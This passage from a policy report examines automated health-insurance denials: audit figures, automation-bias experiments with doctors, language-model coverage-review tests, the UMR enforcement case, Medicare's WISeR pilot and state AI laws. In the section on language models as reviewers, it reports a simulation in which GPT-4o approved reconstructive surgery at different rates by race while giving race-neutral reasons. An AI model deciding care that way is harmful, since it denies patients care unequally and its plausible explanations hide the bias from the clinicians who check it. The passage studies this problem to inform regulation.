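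These cases are relevant to automation, although the office did not study algorithms. Staff who apply a rule such as "one walking aid every five years" are doing what a simple program would do, and the rule is wrong for this patient whoever applies it. Some payment denials did involve software errors, which can affect many claims at once, unlike a clerk's misreading of one file. One insurer's system picked the wrong taxpayer number for a physical therapy provider and rejected the claim as out-of-network. The company told the inspector general that the same fault might have affected 163 other payment requests.

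AHIP called the sample "extraordinarily small," noting that reviewers had raised concerns about only 33 of 247 prior authorization cases from a single week, according to a legal commentary co-written by Arushi Pandya. A simple calculation that ignores the grouping by insurer size puts the true rate for that week between 9% and 18%. But because the sample was random, it can be used to estimate the share of all denials that met Medicare's coverage rules. The 470,000 appeals cannot, because they include only the denials that someone contested. Other limits matter more than the sample's size. The office could judge only the records that insurers handed over, and physicians disagree about medical necessity. Denying a request that met Medicare's coverage rules was also not in itself unlawful in 2019, because Medicare let insurers add their own evidence-based criteria and had not clearly defined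 the limits. A rule that took effect for 2024 coverage is stricter, so the share may have changed since.

Appeals data for 2019 are consistent with anywhere from 6% to about 98% of denials being wrongful. The audit found 13%, near the bottom of that range, so unappealed denials were wrong far less often than appealed ones, at least for prior authorization as a whole. The insurers' preferred assumption, that unappealed denials were correct, also fails, because the audit found about twice as many wrongful denials as appeals could have corrected. Insurers had reversed only about 3% of the prior authorization denials, according to the Advisory Board (2022), a health care research firm, which left roughly three-quarters of the wrongful ones in place. Some of the reversals came only after the inspector general asked for the file.

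Insurers denied about 5% of prior authorization requests in 2018, so the audit's 13% error rate among denials means that they wrongly refused roughly one request in 150. If the same error rate applied to the 4.1 million denials of 2024, insurers would have wrongly refused more than 500,000 requests that year.

The 13% rate does not necessarily apply to post-acute care. Stays in nursing and rehabilitation facilities were among the most common types of care in the wrongful denials, but the sample was too small to calculate a separate rate for them. The inspector general did not re-review any files for the 2026 reports, and the office said its data could not show which denials were inappropriate. It did take the reversals as a sign that insurers had refused some necessary care. It plans to examine a sample of case files on post-acute requests next. Until it does, the evidence on nursing stays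 consists of the overturn rate, the ranges above and individual cases.

### The denials nobody counts

Every figure so far comes from a market where a government requires insurers to report some data. KFF notes that there is no public data on prior authorization in private employers' self-insured plans. The Affordable Care Act requires these plans to disclose their claim denials, but sixteen years after Congress passed it, federal agencies have never put that requirement into effect for employer plans. A 2024 regulation on mental health coverage would have made employers collect some denial counts, but the Trump administration has indicated that it will not enforce the rule.

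States cannot fill the gap because *Gobeille* bars them from requiring self-insured plans to report claims data. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners gathers denial figures from insurers but shares them only with state regulators, apart from a short national summary.

Massachusetts used more detailed data to limit prior authorization in the plans it regulates. In 2025 it required insurers selling fully insured plans to report the number of prior authorization decisions they made for each type of service. Some services, such as physical therapy, drew many requests that insurers almost always approved. The state then barred insurers from requiring prior authorization for those services within their networks. A self-insured employer in Boston did not have to report anything, and the new rule does not apply to its plan.

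The same companies' other business can't be used to estimate the missing numbers either. UnitedHealth's 2025 denial rate for standard requests was 21% in its Marketplace plans and 17% in Medicare Advantage, but only 11% in Medicaid managed care. These rates vary too much to show its rate for the employer plans it administers, and the share of those denials that members appeal is also unknown. PxDx became public only because someone gave ProPublica the records. Under the incentive model, wrongful denials should be most common where patients can win the least and software makes refusing claims inexpensive. Self-insured plans fit that description best, but they are the one large market where the prediction can't be checked. Their administrators have the records needed to check it, but no regulator has made them publish even a denial rate.

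## Experiments on human review of automated recommendations

Insurers usually answer criticism of their software by saying that people make the denials. Cigna's chief executive told a House committee in early 2026 that AI is "never used for a denial," according to KFF Health News' *Red and Blue States Alike Want to Limit AI in Insurance*. Medicare's rules and several state laws also rely on a clinician to approve each denial on medical grounds. This review protects patients only if the clinician notices the software's errors. No published experiment appears to have tested whether insurers' own reviewers do, but researchers have tested doctors, nurses and radiologists.

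### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, researchers first described it in aviation and later found it among clinicians using decision software.

Suppose an insurer's software recommends ending the nursing stay of the woman with the broken hip, and highlights a therapist's note that she walked 100 feet. Another note in her file records that she needs two people to help her out of bed. A reviewer who reads both notes and signs the denial anyway commits what psychologists call an error of commission. If her latest therapy notes are missing and the reviewer doesn't ask for them because the software gave no warning, the reviewer commits an error of omission.

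In *Distributing Risk in an Age of AI* (2026), the law professor Daniel Schwarcz describes two related effects. The first is anchoring, in which a recommendation pulls a reviewer's judgment toward it even when she tries to discount it. The second is that agreeing is easier than disagreeing, because a reviewer who overrides the software has to find reasons, take responsibility and often document the decision.

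### What wrong advice does to doctors

In the summer of 2025, researchers in Pakistan gave 44 physicians six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, including how to check their output. Half could consult ChatGPT's unaltered recommendations, and the other half could consult a version with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports average scores of 84.9% for the first group and 73.3% for the second, a gap of 14 points after adjustment. Since only half the cases contained errors, the loss on those cases was probably closer to 28 points. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether doctors do worse with flawed software than without any.

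*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 46 physicians working in dermatology answered 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw an AI system's answer with the guideline or textbook passages it cited, judged whether any passage supported that answer, and could change their own answer. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

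Their response to the AI depended on whether they thought its citations supported it.

| | A citation seemed to support the AI | No citation seemed to support the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, physician wrong at first: physician switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| AI wrong, physician right at first: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

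The second row covers only 48 decisions. Physicians who were already inclined to accept an answer may also have been more likely to see support for it, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference. The result is still relevant to insurers because some review software presents evidence with its recommendation. In its 2021 test of such a model, UnitedHealthcare attributed the extra denials to evidence that the original reviewers had missed, but passages that did not justify a denial may instead have persuaded some reviewers.

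*AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate. Visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

Experience helps reviewers catch wrong recommendations, but even very experienced reviewers can miss many of them. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

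*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested automation bias in medical experts who estimated the share of tumor cells in tissue samples. The experts abandoned a correct judgment for the AI's wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%. Time pressure did not change that rate. It seemed to make their errors larger, but the data allowed only a simple comparison of averages.

Some trials have found very little harm from automated advice. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists reading lung tissue with AI help adopted its wrong advice in 12 observations, or 0.2% of the total. Experiments that plant errors in half the cases measure how people respond to wrong advice, not how often they will receive it. If the software is accurate, a reviewer who accepts all its recommendations will rarely be wrong.

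Warnings can also help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) repeated the Pakistani design with 72 physicians and a newer model. One group also saw the model's general accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light based on the average rating from three other language models. That group scored 7.6 points higher, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. An insurer could add similar warnings, but they would slow down a process it had automated for speed.

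### How far the results apply to insurers

Nurses are probably the study participants most similar to an insurer's reviewers, since they do much of the first-level work in utilization review. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* reports a pilot study, mostly of nurses, in which participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations even though, on average, they trusted them less than the correct ones. By contrast, 223 dermatologists in a 2025 study mostly relied on their own judgment rather than on AI. The two studies used different tasks, so it is unclear whether the difference in reliance reflects the profession or the task.

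Automation bias should be worse in insurance review than in these experiments, for several reasons. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, while an insurer's reviewer often opens a file that software has already sorted. Experimental subjects had no reason to prefer one answer, but a naviHealth coordinator had a target of staying within 1% of the days the program predicted. The subjects also saw only a handful of cases, whereas Cigna's doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on a claim.

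Other features could make it milder. Reviewers apply written criteria to the same few kinds of request, which may be easier than diagnosis, and they could learn a program's weaknesses over months of use. But to learn them they would need to find out when they were wrong, and patients appeal few denials.

Clinicians who sign off on the software's recommendations will probably miss some of its errors, and more of them when the recommendations come with plausible reasons. The experiments do not show how many errors an insurer's reviewers would miss.

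### Language models as coverage reviewers

The number of errors reviewers need to catch depends on the software, and researchers have begun to test language models on coverage decisions. In *Assessing Eligibility for Anticancer Drug Health Insurance Reimbursement Using Large Language Models*, Seo, Kim and Kim (2026) gave six models South Korea's official rules for covering cancer drugs and files for 222 invented patients. For each of 74 treatments, one patient qualified, one did not, and one had a file too incomplete for a decision.

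The models were right in 77.9% to 88.7% of cases. They handled the clear cases well but recognized only 44.6% to 70.3% of the incomplete ones, usually treating the missing facts as favorable to the patient. The best model wrongly approved 28% of the incomplete cases and wrongly refused 1%. An insurer using such a model would lose money on the wrongful approvals, so it would have a reason to correct them, and overcorrecting would produce wrongful denials.

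*χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents, language models that can operate other software, on a harder task. The agents had to process requests at a simulated insurer by recording each one, checking the plan's policy, passing the request through nurse and physician review, and issuing a decision. They could consult a handbook of 1,290 documents. The best agent completed 41.3% of the utilization review tasks. A case counted as a failure if any required step was wrong, so this figure does not measure how often the final decision was correct. When Chen and colleagues gave two agents 25 of these cases to complete in one session, each completed fewer than 3%. Companies have since released stronger models, so these scores probably understate what current ones can do.

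Across all the tasks Chen and colleagues tested, including hospital paperwork and care management, 35.4% of failures were errors of medical or procedural judgment. Another 13.2% came mostly from misreading a written criterion. A reviewer could catch either kind of error only by checking the record and the policy.

Even the most careful reviewer would miss some errors. Wu, Shanmugam and colleagues (2026), in *Disparities in AI‐Based Prior Authorization for Head and Neck Reconstruction*, had GPT-4o, an older model, act as an insurer's medical reviewer in 19,900 simulations. The model chose between an expensive tissue flap and a cheaper skin graft to rebuild the tongue after cancer surgery, for patients with identical cancers. Among 30-year-old men, it approved the flap for 73% of Asian patients, 60% of white patients and 30% of Black patients. Its written reasons never mentioned race or sex.

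A clinician who read one of those decisions would have seen a sensible explanation for a defensible choice, and only a comparison of many decisions could reveal the pattern. But the pattern was not stable. When the prompt described 30-year-olds by race and high social status, the model approved the flap for 57% of Black patients and 24% of white ones. Wu and colleagues had deliberately left out the details of the tumor. When they added them and told the model that the flap was likely to work better, approvals rose to 98–100% for every combination of age, sex, race and status, but people with a history of drug use still got the flap only 60% of the time.

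### The insurers' pledge and the case for software

In June 2025, the Trump administration announced a six-part pledge by dozens of health insurers to improve prior authorization. The insurers promised that a licensed and qualified clinician would review every denial based on medical necessity, according to the AMA's *Prior Authorization*. AHIP said this commitment "reflects existing practices," so by the industry's own account it changed nothing. The pledge concerns prior authorization, so it would not reach a system like Cigna's PxDx, which denies claims after treatment. A year later, some insurers said they would not carry out every part of the pledge, KFF Health News (2026) reported. AHIP counted 6.5 million fewer prior authorizations, a cut of 11%.

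The pledge also calls for insurers to give at least 80% of electronic approvals in real time in 2027 when the request is complete, according to Medical Economics. An answer in minutes helps a patient waiting in the hospital for a nursing home place, and automatic approvals could leave reviewers more time for difficult cases. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making*, by Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, lists this among the hopes behind insurers' rapid adoption of AI, along with fewer errors.

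Software may also be more consistent than people. In Seo and colleagues' test, each model's accuracy varied by no more than about two points between runs. This consistency is valuable when the rule is right, but software also applies a wrong rule to everyone, such as the insurer's limit of one walking aid every five years.

A more serious objection to compulsory human review, which Schwarcz raises against his own proposals, is that people working with AI often do worse than the AI alone because they reject accurate advice. *AI Consilium* describes three randomized trials in which doctors with a language model did not clearly outperform the model by itself. But a clinician who reviews only proposed denials cannot add a wrongful denial. Any mistakes she introduces would be approvals of unnecessary care, which raise premiums but do not leave a patient untreated. Schwarcz also thinks that policyholders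 deserve a human hearing even when the denial is correct.

### What a rule would have to measure

Schwarcz mainly objects that sign-off requirements do not define review. Medicare's 2023 rule did not specify what a clinician must do, and later guidance added only that an algorithm cannot be the sole basis for a denial, a standard he thinks 1.2 seconds of a doctor's attention might technically satisfy. He says the state laws do not specify how long a reviewer must spend, what she must read, or whether she can disagree with the software without retaliation. This is slightly too strong, since Washington's new law directs reviewers to evaluate the patient's history and circumstances, according to PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions*. Outsiders still cannot easily tell whether a reviewer has done so.

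Time per case is the easiest thing to measure, because the insurer's system can log it. Very short times show that nobody read the file, but longer times are little evidence that somebody did. A legal minimum would encourage reviewers to leave a file open until the time was up.

The disagreement rate, or how often reviewers reject the software's recommendation, is harder to interpret. Suppose one insurer's software proposes 1,000 denials, 20 of them wrong, and reviewers reject only those 20. Another insurer's software also proposes 1,000 denials, but 200 are wrong and reviewers reject only 20 of those. Both insurers would report a disagreement rate of 2%, even though the second let 180 wrongful denials through.

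Regulators could separate the two by using the experimenters' method. An insurer would add cases with known answers to each reviewer's queue, some with a wrong recommendation, and report the share of wrong recommendations the reviewer caught. It could also have reviewers decide a sample of cases before they see the software's output. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, then counting changes from right to wrong as well as corrections. For an insurer, the most important count would be how often reviewers who had decided to approve care denied it after seeing the recommendation.

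The third measure is how many of each reviewer's denials are later reversed. Appeals alone cannot provide this measure, for the same reasons that an overturn rate is a poor error rate. Independent clinicians would have to re-examine a random sample, as the inspector general did for 2019. If they checked 50 denials for each reviewer and found 13% wrong, the margin of error would be about nine points either way, which is precise enough to identify the worst reviewers but not to rank the rest. For naviHealth's 122 medical directors, they would have to review 6,100 files. A high rate for one director would suggest a problem with that director's work, while high rates for nearly all of them would suggest a problem with the criteria, the software or the targets.

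## The enforcement record of federal agencies

No federal rule requires insurers to test their reviewers in any of these ways. Where preemption has displaced state law, federal agencies are still the main public check on how insurers deny care. CMS, the Medicare agency, has written rules about algorithms. The Labor Department has not, but it has brought the clearest case over automatic denials.

### The claims rule for employer plans

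When a plan denies a claim, ERISA gives the member the right to a written notice of the specific reasons and a "full and fair review" by a fiduciary. The Labor Department sets out the details in a regulation that it last thoroughly revised for health claims in 2000, according to *Group Health Plan Claims and Appeals* (2024), a report by the ERISA Advisory Council, which advises the Secretary of Labor.

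The current text, *Claims procedure* in the eCFR (the government's online code of regulations), requires a denial notice to cite the plan terms behind the decision and list any further information that would help the claim. If the administrator relied on an "internal rule, guideline, protocol, or other similar criterion," it must supply that criterion or offer a free copy. If it judged the care unnecessary, it must explain, or offer to explain, the clinical reasoning as it applies to the patient. On appeal, the member can see every relevant document, and the reviewer may not defer to the first decision.

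A patient could use these rights to learn about software. Cigna's list of acceptable codes looks like an internal rule, so a member who asked for it should probably get it. A predicted length of stay is harder to classify, because an administrator could say its reviewer relied on medical criteria, not the prediction. The department has issued no guidance on this.

The rule requires a health professional only on appeal. It does not prohibit an administrator from using software to issue every first denial, and most patients never appeal. The penalty for violations is also weak. If a plan breaks the rule, a member can skip any remaining internal appeals and sue, but she can recover only what ERISA allows.

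In December 2024, the ERISA Advisory Council recommended that the Department of Labor set standards for AI in claims decisions, require trained clinicians to be involved in the first decision, and consider consequences for plans that miss deadlines for urgent claims. DeBofsky, who in 2010 had told senators that ERISA's remedies were weak, chaired the council's work on the subject. In 2025, Representatives Scott and DeSaulnier, senior Democrats on the House committee that oversees the department, complained that the department had delayed releasing the report, removed witnesses' testimony from its website, and not convened the council that year.

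### The UMR case

In July 2023 the Labor Department sued UMR, a UnitedHealth subsidiary and the country's largest third-party administrator. UMR served at least 2,136 self-insured plans and, according to the department, more than five million people. The suit concerned UMR's use of fixed rules to deny claims before anyone looked at them. It did not allege that UMR used AI.

The Department of Labor's *Complaint* (2023) alleges that, for about 371 of the plans, UMR compared the diagnosis codes on an emergency room bill with one of two lists and denied the claim if none of the codes was on the list, without considering anything else. UMR controlled the lists, and the employers never saw them. The plans had to pay whenever a person with average medical knowledge would have thought the symptoms were an emergency. Because a diagnosis comes at the end of a visit, checking it against a list cannot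 show whether the symptoms met that standard. Someone with chest pain may have been right to go to the hospital even if the diagnosis on the bill is indigestion.

According to the complaint, UMR handled urine drug tests even more crudely. It denied every claim for them from August 2015 to August 2018 and told patients that the tests were not medically necessary, although it had applied no standard of necessity. It then began paying for tests done in emergency rooms and urgent care centers, because it had found that 98% of its denials for emergency room tests were overturned on appeal, but it kept denying tests done elsewhere. Critics of insurers say companies should use appeal records to find bad rules, and UMR did so, but only after three years and only for some patients.

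UMR (2023) asked the court to dismiss the part of the suit that would have required it to decide old claims again. It argued that Congress let only members, not the Secretary of Labor, sue over denied benefits, and that an order to reopen claims was not "equitable relief." It relied on *Russell*, *Great-West* and other decisions limiting what members can win, and on a 2021 Ohio ruling against the department in a case involving Macy's. If UMR was right, the department could make an administrator change its methods but could do nothing for people whose claims had already been denied. Georgetown Law's list of the main filings shows no ruling on the question before the parties settled in early 2025, weeks after the Trump administration took over the case.

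The *Consent Order and Judgment* (2025) of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin required UMR to ensure that at least $20.25 million was paid out. Members get $68.85 for each drug test claim, or up to $172.12 if they can prove they paid more. For emergency room claims, UMR reprocesses the bills of current client plans and pays the hospitals. Members of plans that had left UMR can get up to $353.22 per claim if they still have receipts and apply within 165 days. UMR admitted nothing, but it told the court that it no longer used either policy and promised 60 days' notice before bringing one back.

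UMR charges these payments to the employers' plans, since the employers kept the money when UMR refused the claims. But UMR wrote the rules, and it pays only for running the settlement, its own lawyers and a penalty. The department halved the usual penalty of 20% of the recovery and applied it only to the drug test payments, so UMR would owe about $2 million if the whole $20.25 million went to drug tests.

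The states' settlement with the disability insurer Unum is a useful comparison, although disability claims are worth far more than drug tests.

| | Unum, state regulators (2004) | UMR, Labor Department (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Payments on old claims | $676.2 million paid or set aside | At least $20.25 million |
| Who bears those payments | The insurer | Mostly the employers' plans |
| Fine or penalty | $15 million | 10% of the drug test payments |
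| Later checks | Examiners sampled new denials for errors | The department can check that the payments went out |

The last row of the table matters most for software. State examiners found out whether Unum was still denying valid claims, but the UMR order lets the department inspect up to 50 payments a quarter, and those inspections would not reveal a new list of codes.

The case shows that the department can challenge automatic denials without any rule on AI. The department accused UMR of breaching its duties to follow the plans' terms, act prudently and explain denials in its notices. These duties apply whatever technology an administrator uses. But the case ended in a settlement, which sets no precedent, and the department did not have to address the harder situation of a doctor who signs denials in batches.

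### Investigators and priorities

The Labor Department's benefits agency, EBSA, has about one investigator for every 13,000 health and retirement plans, according to Tim Hauser, a senior official who retired in December 2025. He told Bloomberg Government's *Labor Benefits Regulator Staffs for Enforcement Strategy Shift* (2026) that EBSA had lost roughly 40% of its investigators since the start of that year. It had 583 full-time employees in February 2026, down from 946 in fiscal year 2016. The administration has proposed cutting its budget by another $10 million.

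The ratio overstates the difficulty of the job, because investigators can reach many plans through one administrator. A few large administrators process claims for thousands of plans, and the UMR suit covered 2,136 at once. But investigators must first find the practice at issue, and EBSA has little information to work from. In 2016 the department's inspector general concluded that EBSA could not protect people in self-insured plans from improper denials because it had no direct knowledge of denials in any plan it oversaw. A rule proposed that year would have made health plans report how many claims they denied and how many members appealed. Scott and DeSaulnier noted in their letter that the department never finalized the rule, and that only about 3% of health plans file an annual report at all, mainly because small plans have been exempt since 1975.

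EBSA has been hiring more advisers to answer workers' calls. In 2025 it closed 222,246 inquiries and recovered $468.7 million by resolving complaints informally, according to the benefits broker NFP, or about $2,100 per inquiry. Patients can call for free, and an adviser may get a wrongly denied claim paid. But the total includes pensions, so it is a poor measure of recoveries for denied care, and an adviser who fixes one claim may not notice that the same software denied many others.

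In April 2026 EBSA's head, Daniel Aronowitz, set new priorities in the Department of Labor's *Field Assistance Bulletin No. 2026-01* (2026). Under the bulletin, investigators should concentrate on disloyalty, such as misusing plan money, and avoid cases based only on imprudence that "unfairly second-guess process-based fiduciary judgments." They need written approval from senior officials to pursue a theory that is not closely connected to the statute, published guidance or settled case law. The bulletin also says EBSA will keep enforcing claims-processing rules.

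Aronowitz reasonably argues that companies should know the rules before the government sues them. But the department has not said how the claims rule applies to software, so an investigator who thinks an algorithm has made a review unfair may well have a "novel" theory that needs special permission. The department could remove this obstacle by publishing guidance. A case like the one against UMR would probably have a lower priority today, because that complaint alleged imprudence rather than disloyalty, although it also rested on the claims rule.

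### What the Affordable Care Act added

Federal law has also given patients protections that states could not. Before 2010, a state could require outside review of an insurer's denials, as Illinois did in the law at issue in *Rush Prudential*, but it could not extend that right to most members of self-insured plans. The Affordable Care Act extended external review to those plans, and the Treasury, Labor and Health and Human Services departments issued the first rules in July 2010 (Federal Register's *Interim Final Rules for Group Health Plans and Health Insurance Issuers*).

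The same reforms strengthened internal appeals. A plan must let members see their claim file and present evidence and testimony, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2020). According to the ERISA Advisory Council, a plan may not hire, pay, promote or fire reviewers based on how likely they are to support denials. If an administrator held reviewers of employer claims to something like naviHealth's 1% target, the department could argue that the administrator had broken this rule. The administrator would answer that the target measured days of care, not denials.

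A plan must also continue an approved course of treatment while the member appeals a decision to cut it short. This probably would not have helped the woman with the broken hip, because her administrator refused to extend an approved stay rather than cutting it short. An administrator that approves care a few days at a time can largely avoid this requirement.

External review is the most valuable of these rights because it binds the plan and, in urgent cases, is fast enough to get the patient care, which a lawsuit seldom does. But it cannot compensate patients for injuries, and few patients reach it.

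### Medicare's rules on algorithms

Medicare Advantage has the most specific federal rules on algorithms. A 2023 rule and 2024 guidance let plans use software to help make coverage decisions but require them to consider each patient's circumstances.

Jennifer Oliva, a law professor at Indiana University, objects that the rule does not define what it means to "use" an algorithm or to "account for" individual circumstances (The Regulatory Review's *Algorithms Deny Humans Health Care*). The second omission is serious for a program like nH Predict. Its estimate is an average of other people's stays, but an insurer can call it individual because it uses details about the patient. A rule requiring insurers to show how they handled patients who recovered more slowly than predicted would be harder to satisfy through paperwork alone.

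The rule may have been one reason UnitedHealth stopped using nH Predict in prior authorization, although senators were also pressing the company. Humana's denial rate for skilled nursing more than doubled between 2022 and June 2024. Some of those denials may have been correct, and the rule governs how plans decide, not how often they deny care.

According to KFF, CMS proposed further provisions in 2024 on bias and discrimination in Medicare Advantage plans' use of AI, but the Trump administration did not finalize them. Simulations by Wu and colleagues suggested that a clinician reviewing one file at a time would have difficulty noticing such bias.

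The rule that made insurers publish their denial rates also requires them to give patients and doctors the specific reason for a prior authorization denial, but not to say whether software was involved. KFF's May 2026 overview of federal oversight describes the rules on algorithms but mentions no audit or penalty enforcing them against an insurer. Medicare auditors may have examined algorithms without publicizing it, but other insurers would then have learned little from the result.

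### WISeR

CMS itself is also using AI for prior authorization. In January 2026 it began a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Traditional, government-run Medicare had rarely required prior authorization. In those states, doctors who want assurance that Medicare will pay for certain procedures must now submit requests to technology companies, which review them with AI. A licensed clinician must approve any denial, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*.

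The companies earn more when Medicare spends less. When a doctor skips prior authorization, the company reviews the claim before Medicare pays, and CMS's *WISeR Payment Methodology* bases the company's fee for a denial on the spending averted. If Medicare would have paid $5,000 for a claim and the company's share were a hypothetical 10%, the company would earn $500 by denying the claim and nothing by approving it. The company can collect only if the claim fails Medicare's coverage criteria, but the company itself decides whether it does. CMS also adjusts each company's payments by a quality score, which could offset the incentive if wrongful denials lowered the score enough.

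An administrator of a self-insured plan at least has no direct stake in each refusal. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) warns that WISeR could create a large backlog of appeals, as denials did when CMS paid auditors contingency fees. It also notes that a doctor can appeal a refusal only after providing the service and submitting a claim. A doctor who is unwilling to risk providing the service unpaid therefore cannot appeal, and the patient goes without it. Medicare Advantage members, by contrast, can appeal before they receive care.

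Early results are limited. In Texas, the companies approved about 62% of requests at first submission and 84% after further review, according to PYMNTS. More than half of the requests that failed at first were therefore eventually approved, which suggests that most initial refusals resulted from missing paperwork or mistaken first decisions rather than unnecessary care. In Washington, the state hospital association found longer waits at 16 hospitals, according to *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*, from Senator Cantwell's office. Both the senator and the hospitals oppose the program, but waiting times are easy to check.

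KFF, in *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model*, expected the model to have only a modest effect in its first year. The procedures it covers account for a small share of Medicare spending, and most of that spending is on skin substitutes, products used to cover wounds. Spending on them has grown largely because of rising prices, which prior authorization does not directly affect. The National Health Law Program, in *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform*, is more concerned about the precedent, since companies could present their methods as the standard the federal government accepts.

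Little is known outside CMS and its contractors about the pilot's AI software. The EFF, a digital rights group, has sued under the Freedom of Information Act for records about it. Because CMS does not readily disclose how its own contractors' AI works, it is in a poor position to demand disclosure from insurers. Members of Congress introduced a bill in December 2025 to ban the pilot and any similar one, but the National Health Law Program thought the bill unlikely to pass.

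### The FTC and the FDA

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could in theory also act, since it polices unfair and deceptive business practices, including broken promises like those alleged in the surviving claims against UnitedHealth and Humana. But the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 applies the FTC's statute to the business of insurance only where state law does not regulate it. The FTC may therefore be able to act against companies that administer self-insured plans, which ERISA mostly shields from state regulation. It does not appear to have brought such a case over a denial algorithm.

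Oliva wants the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review coverage algorithms before insurers use them. She argues that they are medical devices because approving or refusing coverage decides which treatment a patient gets. The law exempts some software if a clinician can independently check the basis for its recommendation. Oliva thinks insurers could not claim this exemption because they usually call their algorithms proprietary. Insurers would reply that their software only decides what to pay for. The Fifth Circuit's rejection of much the same argument from United in *Corcoran* would help Oliva.

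FDA review would be most useful for tools that make predictions. The agency could, for instance, require naviHealth to test nH Predict's estimates against what later happened to patients. Review would help less with PxDx or UMR's lists, which matched codes as their owners intended. The fault was the rule that a mismatch was reason enough to refuse payment, which the Labor Department can already challenge.

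## State laws on AI in coverage decisions and federal proposals to preempt them

State legislatures have gone further than the Labor Department or Medicare officials in regulating the software that insurers use to review care. More than a dozen states have statutes on the subject, and over half of them passed theirs in 2026. Since 2025, members of Congress and the Trump administration have proposed several ways to preempt state AI laws. Congress had passed none of them by early December 2026, so the state statutes still apply except where ERISA or the Medicare Act preempts them.

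### What the state laws require

California's SB 1120 contains all five requirements that recur in later laws. It took effect on January 1, 2025, according to Proskauer's *This New Year, California Imposes Guardrails on the Use of AI*. Texas followed in 2025 with SB 815, which is shorter but stricter on one point. The quotations in this table come from the California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024) and the act passed by the Texas Legislature.

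| Requirement | Statute | Operative words |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician sign-off | California | Software "shall not deny, delay, or modify health care services" on grounds of medical necessity |
| Individual circumstances | California | Software must not "base its determination solely on a group dataset" |
| Disclosure | California | The insurer's written policies must contain "disclosures pertaining to the use and oversight" of the software |
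| Inspection | Texas | The insurance commissioner "may audit and inspect at any time" a reviewer's use of an automated system |
| Periodic accuracy review | California | Insurers must review the software's results and revise it "to maximize accuracy and reliability" |

California already required a clinician to make medical denials before SB 1120. The older provision allows "no individual, other than a licensed physician" or another competent professional to deny a request on medical grounds, and an insurer could have argued that software is not an individual. SB 1120 closes that gap and lists what the clinician must consider, including the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's own history. The same section of California law requires a denial letter to give the treating doctor the name and direct phone number of the professional responsible. A medical director who denied claims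 as quickly as one at Cigna, who denied 121,000 in two months, could therefore receive a large number of calls.

The Texas act goes further on physician sign-off. A reviewer may not use an automated system to make a denial "wholly or partly," so a physician's signature is no defense if software made part of the decision. The act broadly covers systems that "make, suggest, or recommend" a decision, and it defines an algorithm as "a computerized procedure consisting of a set of steps." Cigna has said that PxDx is not powered by an algorithm, but it would have trouble defending that claim under the Texas definition.

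The act does not define "partly." An insurer would argue that software that can only approve requests makes no part of a denial. The act also covers only refusals of care as unnecessary, inappropriate or experimental, and it exempts software for "administrative support or fraud-detection functions." An insurer could try to describe a refusal over mismatched codes as a billing matter.

California's rule on individual circumstances has a weakness similar to that of Medicare's rule because of the word "solely." The owner of a program like nH Predict could argue that the program complies because it uses patient details.

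### The laws of 2026

RISE, which runs conferences for health plans, counts seven states that passed laws on AI in coverage decisions in 2026 and two more with related laws. The table draws on RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) and *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (2026), by Holland & Knight lawyers Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan. "Downcoding" means paying a claim as if the doctor had provided a cheaper service than the one billed.

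| State and bill | Effective date | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Maryland, HB 1563 | June 1, 2026 | Quarterly reports of denials, by type of service, stating whether the insurer used AI or other software |
| Washington, SB 5395 | June 11, 2026 | Only clinicians may deny on medical grounds; insurers report how many denials AI aided |
| Indiana, HB 1271 | July 1, 2026 | No downcoding by AI unless a professional reviews the medical record |
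| Iowa, HF 2635 | July 1, 2026 | AI may do the first review but may not be the sole basis for a denial, delay or downgrade |
| Alabama, SB 63 | October 1, 2026 | Individual circumstances; annual certificate on group data, discrimination and accuracy |
| Colorado, HB 1139 | January 1, 2027 | Clinician review, individual history, accuracy audits; covers review companies and pharmacy benefit managers too |
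| Georgia, SB 444 | January 1, 2027 | AI may take part in decisions, but a licensed provider must review and approve each denial |
| Utah, SB 319 | January 1, 2027 | Disclosure of AI use to the state, doctors and members; denials must rest on a reviewer's independent judgment |
| Illinois, SB 3114 | January 1, 2028 | Human review of every downcoding decision |

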